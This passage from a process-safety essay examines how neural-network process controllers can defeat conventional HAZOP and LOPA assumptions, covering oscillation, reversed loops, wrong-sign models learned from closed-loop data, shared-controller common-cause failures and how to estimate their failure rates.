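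Evans and colleagues describe a plant that suffered serious damage this way. After maintenance staff changed a valve's packing, the valve began to stick, and control became so poor that operators essentially ran the process by hand. Each cycle lasted hours, so the operators did not realise that feedback was involved, and shifts did not pass on how serious the problem was. In another case, oscillations with a period of several hours began nearly 36 hours before a major insurance loss. Investigators discovered only afterwards that the oscillations had contributed to it. Neither account names the plant or the year, so outsiders can't check them, but they are the clearest published examples of oscillating control leading to plant damage. A HAZOP team working from a "valve frozen" row would have expected a steady drift in one direction rather than oscillation.

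A frozen sensor can also cause oscillation if one controller sets the target of another, an arrangement called cascade control. Ju, Chen and Chang (2004), in *Constructing Fault Trees for Advanced Process Control Systems*, studied a heat exchanger in which a temperature controller sets the target for a steam flow controller. They traced the signs and rough sizes of the changes without a full numerical simulation. Suppose the flow sensor sticks at a high reading:

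1. The flow controller sees too much steam and closes the valve.
2. The process stream cools, so the temperature controller raises the steam target.
3. Once the target passes the stuck reading, the flow controller sees too little steam and opens the valve fully.
4. The stream overheats, the temperature controller lowers the target, and the cycle starts again.

Ju and colleagues say nobody had reported this behaviour before. They also found 25 combinations of faults that could make the stream too cold under cascade control but not under a single loop.

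A learned controller that sends set points to PID loops takes the place of the temperature controller. If the flow sensor sticks at 50 units, the valve moves from one end of its travel to the other each time the flow target crosses 50. Clamping the target between 40 and 60 in the BPCS doesn't prevent this, because 50 is within that range.

Oscillation can start even when every part is working. In *Use of LOPA Concept to Support Automated Simulation-Based HAZOP Study*, Danko, Janošovský and colleagues (2018) simulated a reactor that makes propylene glycol from propylene oxide and water. A PI controller varied the cooling water to hold the reactor at 86°C. They changed the oxide feed by set amounts and ran each change twice, first with the cooling water constant and then with the controller on.

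With 66% more oxide, the reactor oscillated without control, and the controller brought it back to 86°C. With 120% more, or only 17% less, the controller made the upset worse, and Danko and colleagues conclude that control action can itself set off an oscillation. Their procedure would suit a learned controller well, because it runs the same disturbance without the controller and then with it, which shows what the controller adds. However, the procedure needs a model of the process, and theirs represented a single well-mixed vessel.

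### The worst input to a linear process

For a linear process, an engineer can calculate exactly how much worse a moving signal can be than a constant one. The calculation starts from the impulse response h(t), which is how the process variable reacts over time to one brief kick at the input. Any input signal is a series of kicks, so the deviation at time t is

y(t) = ∫₀ᵗ h(τ) · u(t − τ) dτ

If the input must stay between −m and +m, a kick given a time τ ago can contribute at most m·|h(τ)|. Adding up these largest contributions gives

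largest deviation = m · ∫₀^∞ |h(τ)| dτ

An input that switches between −m and +m at the right moments can get as close as we like to this bound, because the effects of all past inputs then have the same sign at the time of the peak. An input held at m eventually gives an output of m · ∫h, in which the positive and negative parts of h partly cancel.

Now take an underdamped second-order process, the standard model of something that overshoots and rings before it settles. Its impulse response swings above and below zero, and the area of each half-cycle is r times the area of the one before. If the first area is A and m is 1, then

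held at the limit: A − rA + r²A − … = A/(1 + r)

switched at the right moments: A + rA + r²A + … = A/(1 − r)

ratio = (1 + r)/(1 − r)

After a single step from rest, the deviation peaks at A at the end of the first half-cycle, where A is 1 + r times the steady effect.

| r | Peak after a single step | Peak with switching |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times the steady effect | 1.2 times |
| 0.25 | 1.25 times | 1.7 times |
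| 0.5 | 1.5 times | 3 times |
| 0.8 | 1.8 times | 9 times |

The row for 0.5 corresponds to quarter-decay tuning, a traditional target for PID loops, in which each peak is a quarter the height of the previous peak on the same side. A loop tuned this way oscillates before settling whenever its set point changes, so the calculation applies most directly to a learned controller that writes set points.

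Suppose the BPCS keeps a temperature set point within 10 K of normal. A single step to one clamp makes the temperature peak at 15 K from normal before it settles at 10 K. Switching between the two clamps in time with the loop's oscillation can raise the peak to 30 K. The peak already reaches 22.5 K after two half-cycles and 28 K after four.

A signal is unlikely to match this timing by chance, but a controller that responds to the temperature takes its timing from the temperature's own swings. This is how badly matched controllers come to work against each other. The factor of 3 is a reason to run a simulation, but it is not a prediction, because on a real plant the valve would often reach the end of its travel and limit the swing.

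In many processes, however, holding the input at its limit causes the largest deviation. If the impulse response never changes sign, then ∫|h| equals |∫h|, and switching between limits can't produce a larger deviation. In the one-variable process used earlier to illustrate actuator limits, with a = 0.9, the effects of one push are 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, all positive, and they add up to the bound of 10. Tanks and heaters usually respond to a valve in the same way if no other control loop sits between them. For a learned controller that moves the valves directly, the rows for a fully open and a fully shut valve may therefore cover the largest deviation, even if the controller switches back and forth, as some trained policies could.

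The exception is a process that first moves the wrong way. If the variable's impulse response has a dip with an area of 0.3 followed by a rise with an area of 1.3, the steady effect is 1.0, but the worst input produces 1.6.

### A semi-batch reactor heated too late

The linear calculation assumes that a valve movement has the same effect regardless of what happened before, which is often untrue in reactive chemistry. In a semi-batch reactor, operators load one reactant at the start and feed the other in slowly, so that it reacts as it arrives. If the vessel is too cold, the second reactant accumulates instead.

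The following numbers are illustrative. The whole feed would heat the contents by 150 K if it reacted and no heat escaped, a figure chemists call the adiabatic temperature rise. The jacket can hold the vessel at either 290 K or 350 K. At 350 K, only 5% of the feed is unreacted at any time. At 290 K, 80% of it is still there when feeding ends. The contents start to decompose at 420 K. At any moment,

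temperature rise still to come = unreacted fraction × 150 K

| Jacket | Unreacted | Rise still to come | Highest temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot throughout | 5% | 7.5 K | 357.5 K |
| Cold throughout | 80% | 120 K | 290 K while the jacket keeps it cold |
| Cold during the feed, then hot | 80% | 120 K | Up to 470 K if the reaction outruns the cooling |

A HAZOP team that listed "jacket stuck hot" and "jacket stuck cold" as separate causes could find a small temperature rise for the first and a slow batch for the second. Neither row covers heating the vessel after it has been cold, though a good process chemist would ask about it because accumulation of unreacted reagent is a well-known hazard. A learned controller might produce this sequence with every output within its limits, cooling hard at first to stay far below a temperature limit and then heating to finish on time.

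As in the simulated polymer reactor, a high-temperature trip would act too late, because the unreacted material would already be in the vessel. An interlock that stops the feed whenever the reactor is below, say, 340 K prevents that material from accumulating.

### Lapp and Powers on loops that act backwards

Fault-tree analysis included faults in direction early on. In 1977 Steven Lapp and Gary Powers published a method for generating fault trees from a digraph, a diagram in which arrows connect the process variables and a number on each arrow gives the direction and rough size of the effect. *Development of a Computer-Aided Fault Tree Synthesis Methodology for Quantitative Risk Analysis* (Wang, 2004) reworks their best-known example, a cooler for hot nitric acid that is fed to a reactor to react with benzene. If the acid arrives too hot, it may cause a runaway reaction.

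A sensor measures the temperature of the acid leaving the cooler, and a controller opens the cooling water valve when the temperature rises. The table shows how a change travels around the loop.

| Link in the loop | Working | Valve stuck | Valve reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acid temperature to sensor signal | + | + | + |
| Sensor signal to controller signal | + | + | + |
| Controller signal to water flow | + | 0 | − |
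| Water flow to acid temperature | − | − | − |
| Product of the signs | − | 0 | + |

If the product is negative, the loop opposes a change in temperature. If it is zero, the loop is inactive, so the acid overheats only if something else disturbs it. If the product is positive, the loop enlarges any error, however small.

Wang reports that Lapp and Powers recognised three circumstances in which a controlled variable leaves its normal range: a disturbance is too large for a working loop, an ordinary disturbance arrives while the loop is inactive, or the loop itself causes the deviation. Wang puts reversed components in the last group, along with components that fail high or low. This affects how often harm occurs, because a reversed valve can cause it without the second event that a stuck valve needs.

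A reversed loop can run away quickly. If a loop normally halves an error every five minutes, a simple reversed version doubles it every five minutes, so an error of 0.5% reaches 50% in about 33 minutes. The valve ends up fully open or fully shut, depending on the direction of the first small error. The usual rows cover both of these final states. If a reversed level loop is draining a vessel, the operator's usual remedy of raising the set point makes it drain faster.

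The published tree for the cooler included a combination of this kind. A trip valve should stop the acid when the cooling water pump shuts down, but if the valve is reversed, hot acid keeps flowing to the reactor.

Few HAZOP worksheets reflect this work. One reason is that engineers expect to find reversals before a plant starts. Wang says that design checks, installation or testing should normally reveal a reversed continuous loop, and her tree for the cooler lists failures of the sensor, controller and valve without a separate entry for reversal. Ju and colleagues leave out reversals because inspection before start-up almost always removes them. Design standards can have a similar gap. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Fail-Safe Design of Process Control Loops* (2006) defines the direction of a controller's action and covers losses of power, air and signal, but it excludes internal instrument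 failures.

The method was also hard to use, so a HAZOP team working through 100 drawings had little reason to adopt it. Kumamoto, Henley and Inoue (1981), in *Signal-Flow-Based Graphs for Failure-Mode Analysis of Systems with Control Loops*, wrote that control loops make this kind of analysis with fault trees "extremely difficult". The nitric acid example caused so much discussion that the method's inventors, Lapp and Powers, defended it in a follow-up note, *Update of Lapp-Powers Fault-Tree Synthesis Algorithm* (1979).

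It is sensible to rely on pre-start checks for valves and wiring, which normally still act in the same direction a year after the test. But a learned controller's direction of action may depend on conditions, or change when engineers retrain it.

### Crossed signals and changing signs

Swapped wiring can reverse a loop even if each valve moves correctly on command. Suppose an electrician exchanges the valve signals of two separators, A and B. When the level in A rises, A's controller opens valve B, and the level in B falls. B's controller then closes valve A, so the level in A rises further. If we count signs as Lapp and Powers did, the path contains two negative links, which multiply to a positive. One separator fills while the other drains towards gas blow-through.

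A mistake in the software table that matches outputs to valves would have the same effect in a controller with 13 outputs. A technician can find it by moving one output at a time and watching which valve responds. The test is worth repeating after retraining, because the new model might list its outputs in a different order.

The process's response to a control action can also reverse. In the reactor that turns A into B and then C, the concentration of B rises with flow up to about 5 m³ an hour, then falls. If an integral controller raises the flow past this peak to increase the concentration, the concentration drops instead, so the controller keeps raising the flow until the valve is fully open.

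In the simulation by Danko and colleagues, more than doubling the oxide feed moved the uncontrolled reactor to a cooler steady state, although the reaction gives off heat. The oxide enters at 26°C and there is too little water to react with the extra oxide, so most of it probably cools the vessel. An engineer who expected more reactant to produce more heat would predict the temperature change in the wrong direction.

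A learned controller may do better than a PID loop here. If its training covered both sides of the peak, it can learn where to reverse its action, and the hybrid controller that Bloor and colleagues tested stayed stable after such training. But the peak can move as the feed changes or a catalyst ages, and the network would then reverse in the wrong place.

### Models that learn the controller instead of the plant

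A model can also acquire the wrong sign from perfectly accurate data. Suppose engineers want to learn how a heating valve affects a temperature, and they have records from a period when a controller was already running. Let y be the temperature's deviation from its set point, u the movement of the valve, G the true effect of the valve and d the disturbances. Then

y = G·u + d

The existing controller reduces the heating when the temperature is too high:

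u = −C·y

Rearranging the second equation gives y = −u/C. Every point in the records lies on this line whatever the value of G, so a straight-line fit of temperature against valve movement gives a slope of −1/C. If G is 2 and C is 5, the slope is −0.2, which has the wrong sign and is a tenth of the true size. More data of the same kind will not improve the estimate.

For example, a disturbance of 11 units leaves the temperature 1 unit high and the valve 5 units below normal, since 2 × (−5) + 11 = 1. In the fitted model, less heating causes the higher temperature. To raise the temperature by 1 unit, a predictive controller using this model would reduce the heating by 5 units, and the temperature would fall by 10. The controller would cut the heating further at the next step.

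Operators who adjust a valve by hand create the same pattern, because they also turn the heating down when the temperature is high. This is a concern for any model that learns from historical plant data, including the network in the ENEOS system, though nothing published suggests that this network has the fault.

Moving the valve on purpose during data collection helps, but less than we might expect. If engineers add deliberate, random moves e, so that u = −C·y + e, a straight-line fit returns

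(G·E − C·D) / (E + C²·D)

where E is the variance of the deliberate moves and D that of the disturbances. With the same G and C, the sign is still wrong until E is more than 2.5 times D. Even when E is ten times D, the fit gives only 0.43.

A better method uses the record of the deliberate moves themselves. The disturbances have nothing to do with e, so engineers can measure how much the temperature varies with e and divide by how much the valve varies with e:

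cov(e, y) / cov(e, u) = G

In the example this gives 2, the true value, apart from sampling error. The derivation simplifies by treating the valve's effect as immediate. On a real plant the effect comes later than the move, and a model that handles the timing and the disturbances carefully can often recover the right sign from ordinary records. A simple fit to hourly averages is much less likely to.

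### Rate limits, detectors and trips

The safeguards for these faults differ, and some that work well for one do nothing for another.

| Fault | Most useful safeguard | Weak safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Fast switching of an output or set point | Rate limit in the BPCS | Clamp on a set point |
| Slow cycling from a sticky valve | Oscillation detection, then valve repair | Rate limit |
| Stuck sensor inside a cascade | Comparison with a second sensor; trip on the outer variable | Clamp on a set point |
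| Accumulation followed by heating | Interlock that stops the feed when the vessel is cold | High-temperature trip |
| Swapped or reversed signals | Test of each output before start-up and after retraining; trip | Rate limit, which only slows the runaway |
| Sign that changes with conditions | Clamp that keeps the process on one side of the peak; trip | Test at one operating point |
| Model with the wrong sign | Deliberate valve moves to check the model; trip | More data from normal operation |

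A rate limit on the temperature set point can reduce how far an oscillating signal moves the temperature. If each half-cycle of the loop lasts ten minutes and the BPCS lets the set point move by 0.5 K a minute, a set point that reverses in time with the loop can move only 5 K between reversals, or 2.5 K either side of its middle value. If the loop amplifies that swing threefold, the temperature swings by 7.5 K either side of the middle value. The clamp keeps the middle value within 7.5 K of normal, so this kind of signal can move the temperature by at most 15 K, compared with 30 K without the rate limit. The same limit would not have helped with a valve that took hours to complete a cycle.

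A simple oscillation detector records each time a variable crosses its set point and raises an alert if the crossings come at regular intervals with large swings in between. It needs several swings to distinguish a cycle from an ordinary upset. In the set-point example, the temperature is already within 2 K of its worst peak after four half-cycles, so a detector that waits for four is too late. It would be far more useful for a slow cycle. If the oscillation before the insurance loss had a period of six hours, four half-cycles would have taken 12 hours and left about a day to act.

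A trip can also prevent harm from a swinging or reversed valve, but only if it acts early enough. In the reversed loop whose error doubles every five minutes, a trip set at half the dangerous deviation leaves only five minutes to stop the process, even though the error may have been growing unseen for half an hour. An alarm at a quarter of the dangerous deviation would give the operator five minutes before the trip.

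After a trip, the same fault is likely to return. AIChE's *Look Out for Sluggish Control Systems* (2019) notes that control problems are rarely random, and that a problem that goes away by itself can come back and do more damage. A reversed signal or a wrong-sign model may trip the plant soon after every restart until somebody corrects it. Evans and colleagues point out that fluctuating flow increases the rate of trips, so a LOPA analyst who counts only component failures will underestimate how often the plant needs its safety system.

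## Whether several wrong outputs count as one failure

The "double jeopardy" rule allows a HAZOP team to leave out scenarios that need two independent failures at the same time, and people often invoke it when somebody suggests that two valves might go wrong together. For the heated reactor, the team may leave out the 55 K rise if separate loops control the heating and the coolant, because both loops would have to fail. If one controller moves both valves, a single failure can cause the rise, so the team has to consider it.

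### What the rule covers

Poland's technical inspection office, UDT (2025), traces the rule to the API's guidance on relief systems. In the 1997 edition, the API told designers not to assume two causes of overpressure at once if the causes were independent, meaning they had no process, mechanical or electrical link. The 2014 edition used the name "double jeopardy". That year, the Center for Chemical Process Safety, part of AIChE, defined the term for hazard studies as two independent initiating events, or other revealed failures, occurring at the same time.

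The word "revealed" excludes hidden faults from the rule. A control valve stuck open may show no sign of trouble until the controller tries to close it months later, and a second failure could occur in the meantime. Under API 521, designers should therefore treat a hidden fault as an existing condition of the plant. In an example from the refining magazine PTQ (2022), a rarely used bypass valve fails unnoticed and an unrelated upset follows, which does not count as double jeopardy.

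The rule also doesn't apply to failed safeguards. The Process Improvement Institute, Bridges's consultancy, points out that nearly every serious scenario consists of a cause followed by safeguards that fail. A team that refused to consider a failed relief valve after a failed loop would have very few serious scenarios left to study. The institute's example of real double jeopardy is a reactor that receives too much catalyst and also loses its agitator.

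Teams applying the rule must also consider common causes. In another of the Process Improvement Institute's examples, two electric pumps feed a hydrocracker, a high-pressure refinery unit. The unit loses production if one pump stops, but if both stop, hot material at 1,500 pounds per square inch may flow back towards a feed tank at 150. Some teams would list the second pump as a safeguard against failure of the first. But a power loss at the refinery stops both pumps, and nearly all teams would record "power loss" as one cause.

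UDT gives an example that closely resembles the case of a learned controller. Two sources at 5 and 6 megapascals feed a vessel built for 1. If separate devices reduce the two pressures, and an alarm quickly reveals the failure of either, the relief valve needs to handle only the larger of the two flows. If one pressure controller drives both pressure-reducing valves, a single failure opens both, and the relief valve must handle both flows together. This reasoning does not depend on how the controller works, so it applies equally to a neural network.

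When a network sends bad outputs to two valves, the worksheet should show one failure, of the controller, with two effects. The valves haven't failed, because they move to the positions the signals specify. The event therefore doesn't strictly meet the definition of a common-cause failure in IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems. Primatech's *Changes in the Second Edition of IEC 61511* gives that definition as concurrent failures of different devices that result from a single event and do not cause one another.

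### What the rule saves

A plant with 200 control loops has 19,900 pairs. At one minute a pair, a team would need 332 hours to consider them all, before looking at any combination of three. The Process Improvement Institute says the rule's purpose was to stop teams wasting time this way. It adds that a plant with enough safeguards against each cause separately very likely has enough against the rare combination.

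Primatech's *Multiple Failures in PHA* (process hazard analysis, the general name for studies such as HAZOP) describes a similar argument and then criticises it. The argument is that anything that makes one of the failures less likely also makes the combination less likely, so a team that deals with single failures has already partly addressed double ones.

Both arguments are sensible for separate loops, and the arithmetic supports them. Suppose each of two loops fails λ times a year and each fault lasts a time τ, in years. At any moment, the chance that the first loop is already faulty is about λτ. The second loop fails λ times a year, so it fails during a fault in the first about λ × λτ times a year. The faults can also come in the opposite order, which gives

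frequency of overlap = 2λ²τ

With λ at 0.1 a year and faults that last a week,

2 × 0.1 × 0.1 × (7/365) = 0.0004 a year

or about once in 2,600 years. For two independent failures at nearly the same instant, the Process Improvement Institute suggests about one chance in 10,000 a year.

If one controller sets both outputs, a single failure can make both wrong at once. The frequency of the combination is then the rate of such failures. If that rate is also 0.1 a year, the combination is about 260 times as frequent as with separate loops, though the ratio depends on how long the faults last.

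| How long each fault lasts | Both loops faulty, separate controllers | Both outputs wrong, one controller | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 0.000009 a year | 0.1 a year | 11,000 |
| 1 week | 0.0004 a year | 0.1 a year | 260 |
| 6 months | 0.01 a year | 0.1 a year | 10 |

UDT assumes that restoring a safe state takes four hours, obtains the figure in the first row and concludes that a team may dismiss the scenario. It also shows that an analyst who ignores duration and just multiplies 0.1 by 0.1 gets 0.01 a year, which is too high to dismiss. As Bridges and colleagues point out, the product of two frequencies has units of "per year squared", so it isn't a frequency. By coincidence, 0.01 is the right answer for faults that last six months, which is the average duration of a hidden fault that only a yearly test would find.

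The ratio of 260 assumes that every failure of the shared controller affects both outputs harmfully, and some won't. But with week-long faults, even if only one controller failure in 260 makes both outputs wrong, that will happen as often as two independent faults would overlap.

### Objections from people who lead these studies

Baybutt (2013), in *Treatment of multiple failures in process hazard analysis*, warns that teams may miss important scenarios and underestimate risks if they do not address multiple failures. The Primatech note, which refers readers to this article, says that dependent failures "can be as likely as single failures", because they reduce to a single failure. It gives the example of two distillation columns that share an overhead system. If the level controllers on both columns fail together, the overhead system may receive more liquid than it can handle. A control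 engineer could cause this by making the same set point error on both, and more reliable controllers would not prevent it.

Primatech also argues that safeguards against single failures may not be enough. If each failure alone has only a minor consequence, the team may decide that it needs no safeguard, and then nothing protects the plant against the combination. The 13 "minor" rows that added up to 65 K in an earlier example would leave a reactor exposed in this way.

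Teams can also apply the rule far too widely without anyone noticing. H2tools (2025) describes a process safety coordinator who joined a review at a site new to her and found the team discarding scenarios because they required more than one failure. The team leader told her that the site had worked this way for years and that none of its many auditors and government inspectors had objected.

The Process Improvement Institute tells teams that HAZOP can't find every double jeopardy scenario and that they shouldn't try, but that they should discuss any that seem credible. It reasons that if an experienced operator brings up a combination, it has probably happened to somebody. The institute says its studies still take a third to a half as long as other people's, though it is describing its own product.

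Its main example is the 2008 explosion at the Bayer CropScience plant in West Virginia. During a restart, material that was too concentrated entered a vessel called the residue treater, which nobody had first filled with solvent. These two errors had different immediate causes. The temperature interlock was bypassed, and the relief valve was too small for the runaway reaction. According to the institute, the designers had not sized the valve for both errors together because the people who studied continuous operation had not considered the combination credible, and nobody had done a HAZOP of the start-up procedure.

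The institute attributes such coincidences to conditions that affect everyone on a site. If fatigue during a long restart makes each person 20 times as likely to make a mistake, two people's mistakes coincide 20 × 20 = 400 times as often. It also gives the example of aircraft mechanics, who used to work on several engines of one aircraft on the same day and sometimes repeated a mistake on each, until the American regulator required airlines to stagger the work. A company that installs the same retrained model on several units on the same day takes a similar risk, and could reduce it by staggering the installations.

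Very small calculated frequencies are suspect for the same reason. Bridges and colleagues regard a calculated accident risk below one in 10,000 a year as meaningless, because mistakes by the same operations and maintenance staff probably outweigh everything in the calculation. UDT's figure of nine in a million is for two separate regulators both failing, not for an accident, but it has the same weakness, because two technicians from one workshop may have calibrated both regulators wrongly.

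### One network on the debutaniser

Feltoe's debutaniser worksheet has a separate pair of rows for each loop. Suppose a network takes over the feed, the reflux and the heat to the reboiler. Suppose also that too much feed, too little reflux and too much heat would together overpressure the column, although no one of them would. With three separate loops that each fail 0.1 times a year for a week,

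frequency of all three together = 3λ³τ² = 0.000001 a year

A team could reasonably ignore a combination that happens about once in 900,000 years. But if the network sets all three outputs wrongly once in 10 years, the combination happens about 90,000 times as often. Even if only one network failure in 100 affected all three outputs in the harmful direction, the combination would happen about 900 times as often.

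The difference also affects the LOPA. If the column's relief valve fails one time in 100 and is large enough for the combined case, the network's 0.1 failures a year lead to 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 accidents a year. A company that tolerates one accident in 100,000 years would need to reduce that by another factor of 100, for example with a separate high-pressure trip. If the valve is only large enough for one wrong output, the analyst can't credit it in this scenario.

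The worksheet therefore needs a row with a cause such as "column controller sets feed, reflux and heat wrongly together". The single-valve rows should stay, because valves still stick one at a time. But the analyst shouldn't also add 0.1 network failures a year to each of these rows, because that would count the same failure three times as a minor upset instead of once as a serious one.

### Where 0.1 a year comes from

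The figure of 0.1 failures a year has little to do with any particular controller. In a podcast from the consultancy Kenexis, its president Ed Marszal, a member of the American committee on the subject since 1994, explains that it comes from one sentence in IEC 61511. Clause 8.2.2 forbids analysts to assume that dangerous BPCS failures start accidents less often than 10⁻⁵ times an hour. A year has 8,760 hours, so

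10⁻⁵ × 8,760 = 0.09 a year

or about once in 11 years. Most companies round this to once in ten.

Under the standard, controllers that fail dangerously less often than this limit are in the range for safety integrity level 1 (SIL 1), the lowest grade for safety equipment. Anyone who claims a lower rate is in effect claiming to have a SIL 1 controller, and must design, test and maintain it as one. HSE uses the same limit, and expects companies to support whatever rate they claim with operating experience in a similar application, a reliability analysis or industry data.

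Marszal says engineers constantly complain about the figure of 0.1 dangerous failures per loop per year, and he agrees that it is pessimistic for random hardware faults. At that rate, a small plant with 100 loops would have ten dangerous failures a year, or nearly one a month. Beedle (2020), in *Calculating yourself into a corner using LOPA*, makes the same point with 200 loops, where a dangerous failure would occur every couple of weeks. He asked the teams in his LOPA studies about their experience, reviewed how often their trips had acted, and concluded that 0.1 is at the high end. He adds that most instruments drift gradually, which often gives operators ample time to correct them, so sudden dangerous failures are rarer still.

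Marszal and Beedle both keep the figure at 0.1 rather than recommend a lower one. Marszal defends it because people often change control loops without a formal review or leave them in manual, and hardware statistics omit such mistakes. Beedle keeps it because a lower figure would trigger the requirements for SIL-rated equipment.

The clause limits how low a failure rate analysts can assume, but it doesn't establish that 0.1 is high enough for a learned controller. The margin that Marszal and Beedle describe comes from long experience with conventional loops, and nobody has published comparable experience with learned ones. An analyst can therefore comply with the clause by entering 0.1 for a new network without showing that the network fails that rarely.

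### Errors that return with the same conditions

A rate of 0.1 a year suggests a part that breaks at unpredictable times. A network with fixed weights and no memory always gives the same outputs for the same inputs, so its errors return with the conditions that cause them, as with the crude oil cargoes in an earlier example. *Standards for Computer Control in the Process Sector* (Brazendale, 1995) describes how the draft of the main functional safety standard dealt separately with random hardware faults, common-cause faults, and systematic faults in both hardware and software. A network's bad output is a systematic fault. On this view, an average of 0.1 a year gives little information about when the network will fail, because that depends on when those conditions recur.

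Leveson's objection to treating every accident as a failure also applies here. A failure rate for the computer in Kletz's reactor would have been irrelevant.

The reply is that the conditions themselves arrive at times nobody can predict exactly, and an analyst can count them. If a condition occurs n times a year and the controller mishandles a fraction p of these occasions, then

frequency = n · p

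LOPA analysts already calculate the frequency of human error this way. In Beedle's example, operators fill a vessel twice a year and make a mistake one time in ten, so the analyst enters 0.2 errors a year. Suppose a plant with a learned controller has 50 feed changes a year, and the network mishandles one in 1,000. The plant also starts up twice a year, and the network mishandles one start-up in 20. The network then makes 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.15 errors a year. Two-thirds of these come from start-ups, so the engineers know to restrict the controller there.

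This reply seems right to me about the frequency, but the multiplication that follows in LOPA needs more care. "One start-up in 20" may mean every start-up in freezing weather. Bridges and colleagues describe a similar problem with an electrically heated water pipe in Houston. If the heating loses power once a year and the weather is below freezing for one week in 52, multiplying the two gives 0.02 freezes a year. But if the freezing weather causes the power failure, the pipe freezes once a year. Likewise, if cold weather both causes the network's errors and blocks the pipe to a pressure sensor, the analyst cannot multiply the network's error rate by the trip's usual failure probability.

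So a frequency can be meaningful for errors that recur, provided someone estimates it from the conditions that cause them rather than from the 10⁻⁵ floor.

### How often shared logic fails

Many conventional loops already share a processor, but engineers have a good reason not to worry much about it. *Applicability of LOPA Summation on Scenarios with Multiple Bpcs Failure* (2024) makes the case most directly. Its abstract puts the failure rate of the logic solver, the part that does the calculation, at least two orders of magnitude below that of the sensor and valve, so the logic is still working in about 99 out of 100 loop failures.

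If a loop fails 0.1 times a year, its logic then fails at most about 0.001 times a year. That is more than twice the 0.0004 for two independent week-long faults, so shared logic could matter even for ordinary loops. Beedle gives two reasons why it usually doesn't. A failure of the whole BPCS would probably shut down most of the plant, including whatever feeds the vessel. A fault that affected only two particular loops would be extremely unlikely unless they shared something specific, such as an input/output card.

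A learned controller weakens both reasons. Its processor may be as reliable as any other, but its calculation can be wrong even when the hardware works properly. A bad tuning constant in a set of PID loops directly affects one valve, whereas the same layers of fitted numbers in a network usually contribute to all the outputs, so an error there can affect several valves at once. The rest of the plant keeps running because nothing has shut it down.

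A single sensor fault can also cause several wrong outputs. In conventional control, a bad reading normally moves only the valve in its own loop, but a network may use that reading to set every valve. The Kawasaki system uses 930 sensors. If each failed 0.1 times a year, there would be 93 sensor faults a year. If one in 1,000 of those faults made several valves move harmfully, the joint failure rate would be about 0.09 a year, which is about the same as the IEC floor, even if the network itself made no errors.

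However, a network that reads many overlapping measurements may tolerate one bad reading better than a PID loop that relies on a single measurement. Software can also compare readings and reject outliers. The one-in-1,000 figure is only an illustration, and a well-designed system might do much better. But the 99-to-1 split comes from conventional equipment, and there's no reason to expect the same split when the shared part does so much more.

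A second processor doesn't solve the problem if it runs the same network. HSE calls redundant control processors of the same design "extremely vulnerable to common mode failure". Two copies of one network with the same inputs will calculate the same wrong output, so comparing them won't reveal the error. Two networks trained separately on the same plant data might disagree more often, but neither would have been trained on conditions missing from that data.

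### What LOPA requires before it credits two BPCS functions

The same question of sharing comes up when the BPCS protects the plant. In a second Kenexis podcast, Marszal explains how IEC 61511 limits the risk reduction an analyst may credit to the BPCS. A BPCS function that isn't built to the standard's requirements for safety systems can be credited with reducing risk by a factor of ten at most. The analyst may credit one further BPCS function if the BPCS caused the upset, and two if something else did.

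His example is a fired heater that loses the flow of liquid through its tubes. If the flow control loop failed, the BPCS could raise an alarm for hot tubes and turn the burners down to a minimum flame, but the analyst may count only one of these. In practice it would have to be the alarm, because the burner function uses the same flow sensor as the failed loop. If a pump had failed instead, the analyst could count both.

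Marszal would let two such functions share the central processor, but not sensors, cards or valves. Bridges and colleagues want the processors to be separate too. Under both positions, a standby processor does not provide independence, because a note in the standard, which Marszal quotes, says that a hot backup is not independent of the main controller.

A short calculation shows why the quality of the shared part matters. Suppose each function's own equipment fails one time in ten when needed, and the shared part fails with probability s. Then

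probability that both functions fail = s + (1 − s) × 0.1 × 0.1

| Shared part fails | Both functions fail | Risk reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.010 | 100 |
| 1 time in 1,000 | 0.011 | 91 |
| 1 time in 10 | 0.109 | 9 |

With a good processor, two functions come close to the factor of 100 that the standard allows. Marszal says fault trees confirm this, and also that the shared parts prevent a factor of 1,000. In the last row, two functions that depend on one unreliable network are worth no more than a single function.

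If a learned controller causes the upset, any credited BPCS function should therefore work without the network and use a different sensor. A supplier might argue that a learned controller in its own station is not part of the BPCS, so the analyst can credit two BPCS functions against its failures. The clauses that Marszal reads out do not mention such a station. It would be safer to count the station as part of the BPCS, especially if its outputs pass through the control system that would have to provide the protection.

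### Data that would settle the rate

Ordinary maintenance records won't be enough. *PERD Where For Art Thou Failure Rate Data* (2001) describes an industry database that records an instrument loop's boundary, its function and whether it runs continuously or in batches. For a learned controller, each record would also need the model version, the plant conditions at the time and every wrong output, not just the one that led to the complaint. Bridges and colleagues found that sites often leave out failures that somebody corrected before they caused trouble. With a learned controller, these would include the times an operator switched it off as a precaution.

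Plants should also count the occasions on which nothing went wrong. The earlier limit for fault-free years applies here too, so after n feed changes without an error, the probability of an error per change is below about 3/n, as long as those changes are typical of future ones. A plant needs 300 feed changes without an error to show that it mishandles fewer than one in 100. At one change a week, that takes about six years.

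A team can't realistically show that two outputs are independent by counting failures. If faults last a week, the team would have to show that fewer than one controller failure in 260 affects both outputs. That would take about 780 failures, none affecting both, or 39 years of records from a plant with 200 loops that each fail 0.1 times a year. Engineers have to establish independence from the design, by separating the equipment and the calculations.

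A simulator can answer part of the question much sooner. Engineers could make each of the 930 sensors at a unit like Kawasaki's read high, read low and freeze in turn, and record how many valves the network moves and how far. Each operating condition would need 2,790 runs, which would take under two days at a minute a run. The results would replace the assumed one in 1,000 with a measured proportion for sensor faults. They would not show how often the network goes wrong when every sensor is working, because the network trained on the simulator and both may be wrong in the same conditions.

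## Whether operators would notice

A simulator can show how far a network moves the valves after a sensor fault, but not whether anyone in the control room would notice. Many worksheets list safeguards that depend on someone noticing. The separator row includes "low-level alarm and operator response", and other worksheets list only "operator observation". In a LOPA, such an entry often lets the analyst divide the accident frequency by ten.

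### What earns the credit

The factor of ten comes from the usual assumption that a trained operator fails to respond correctly to an alarm one time in ten. An analyst can use that figure only if an indication still works after the failure that started the scenario, the operator has enough time to act, the procedures give a specific action, and operators have trained for it and passed tests. "Operator observation" doesn't qualify because it doesn't identify what the operator would see or do.

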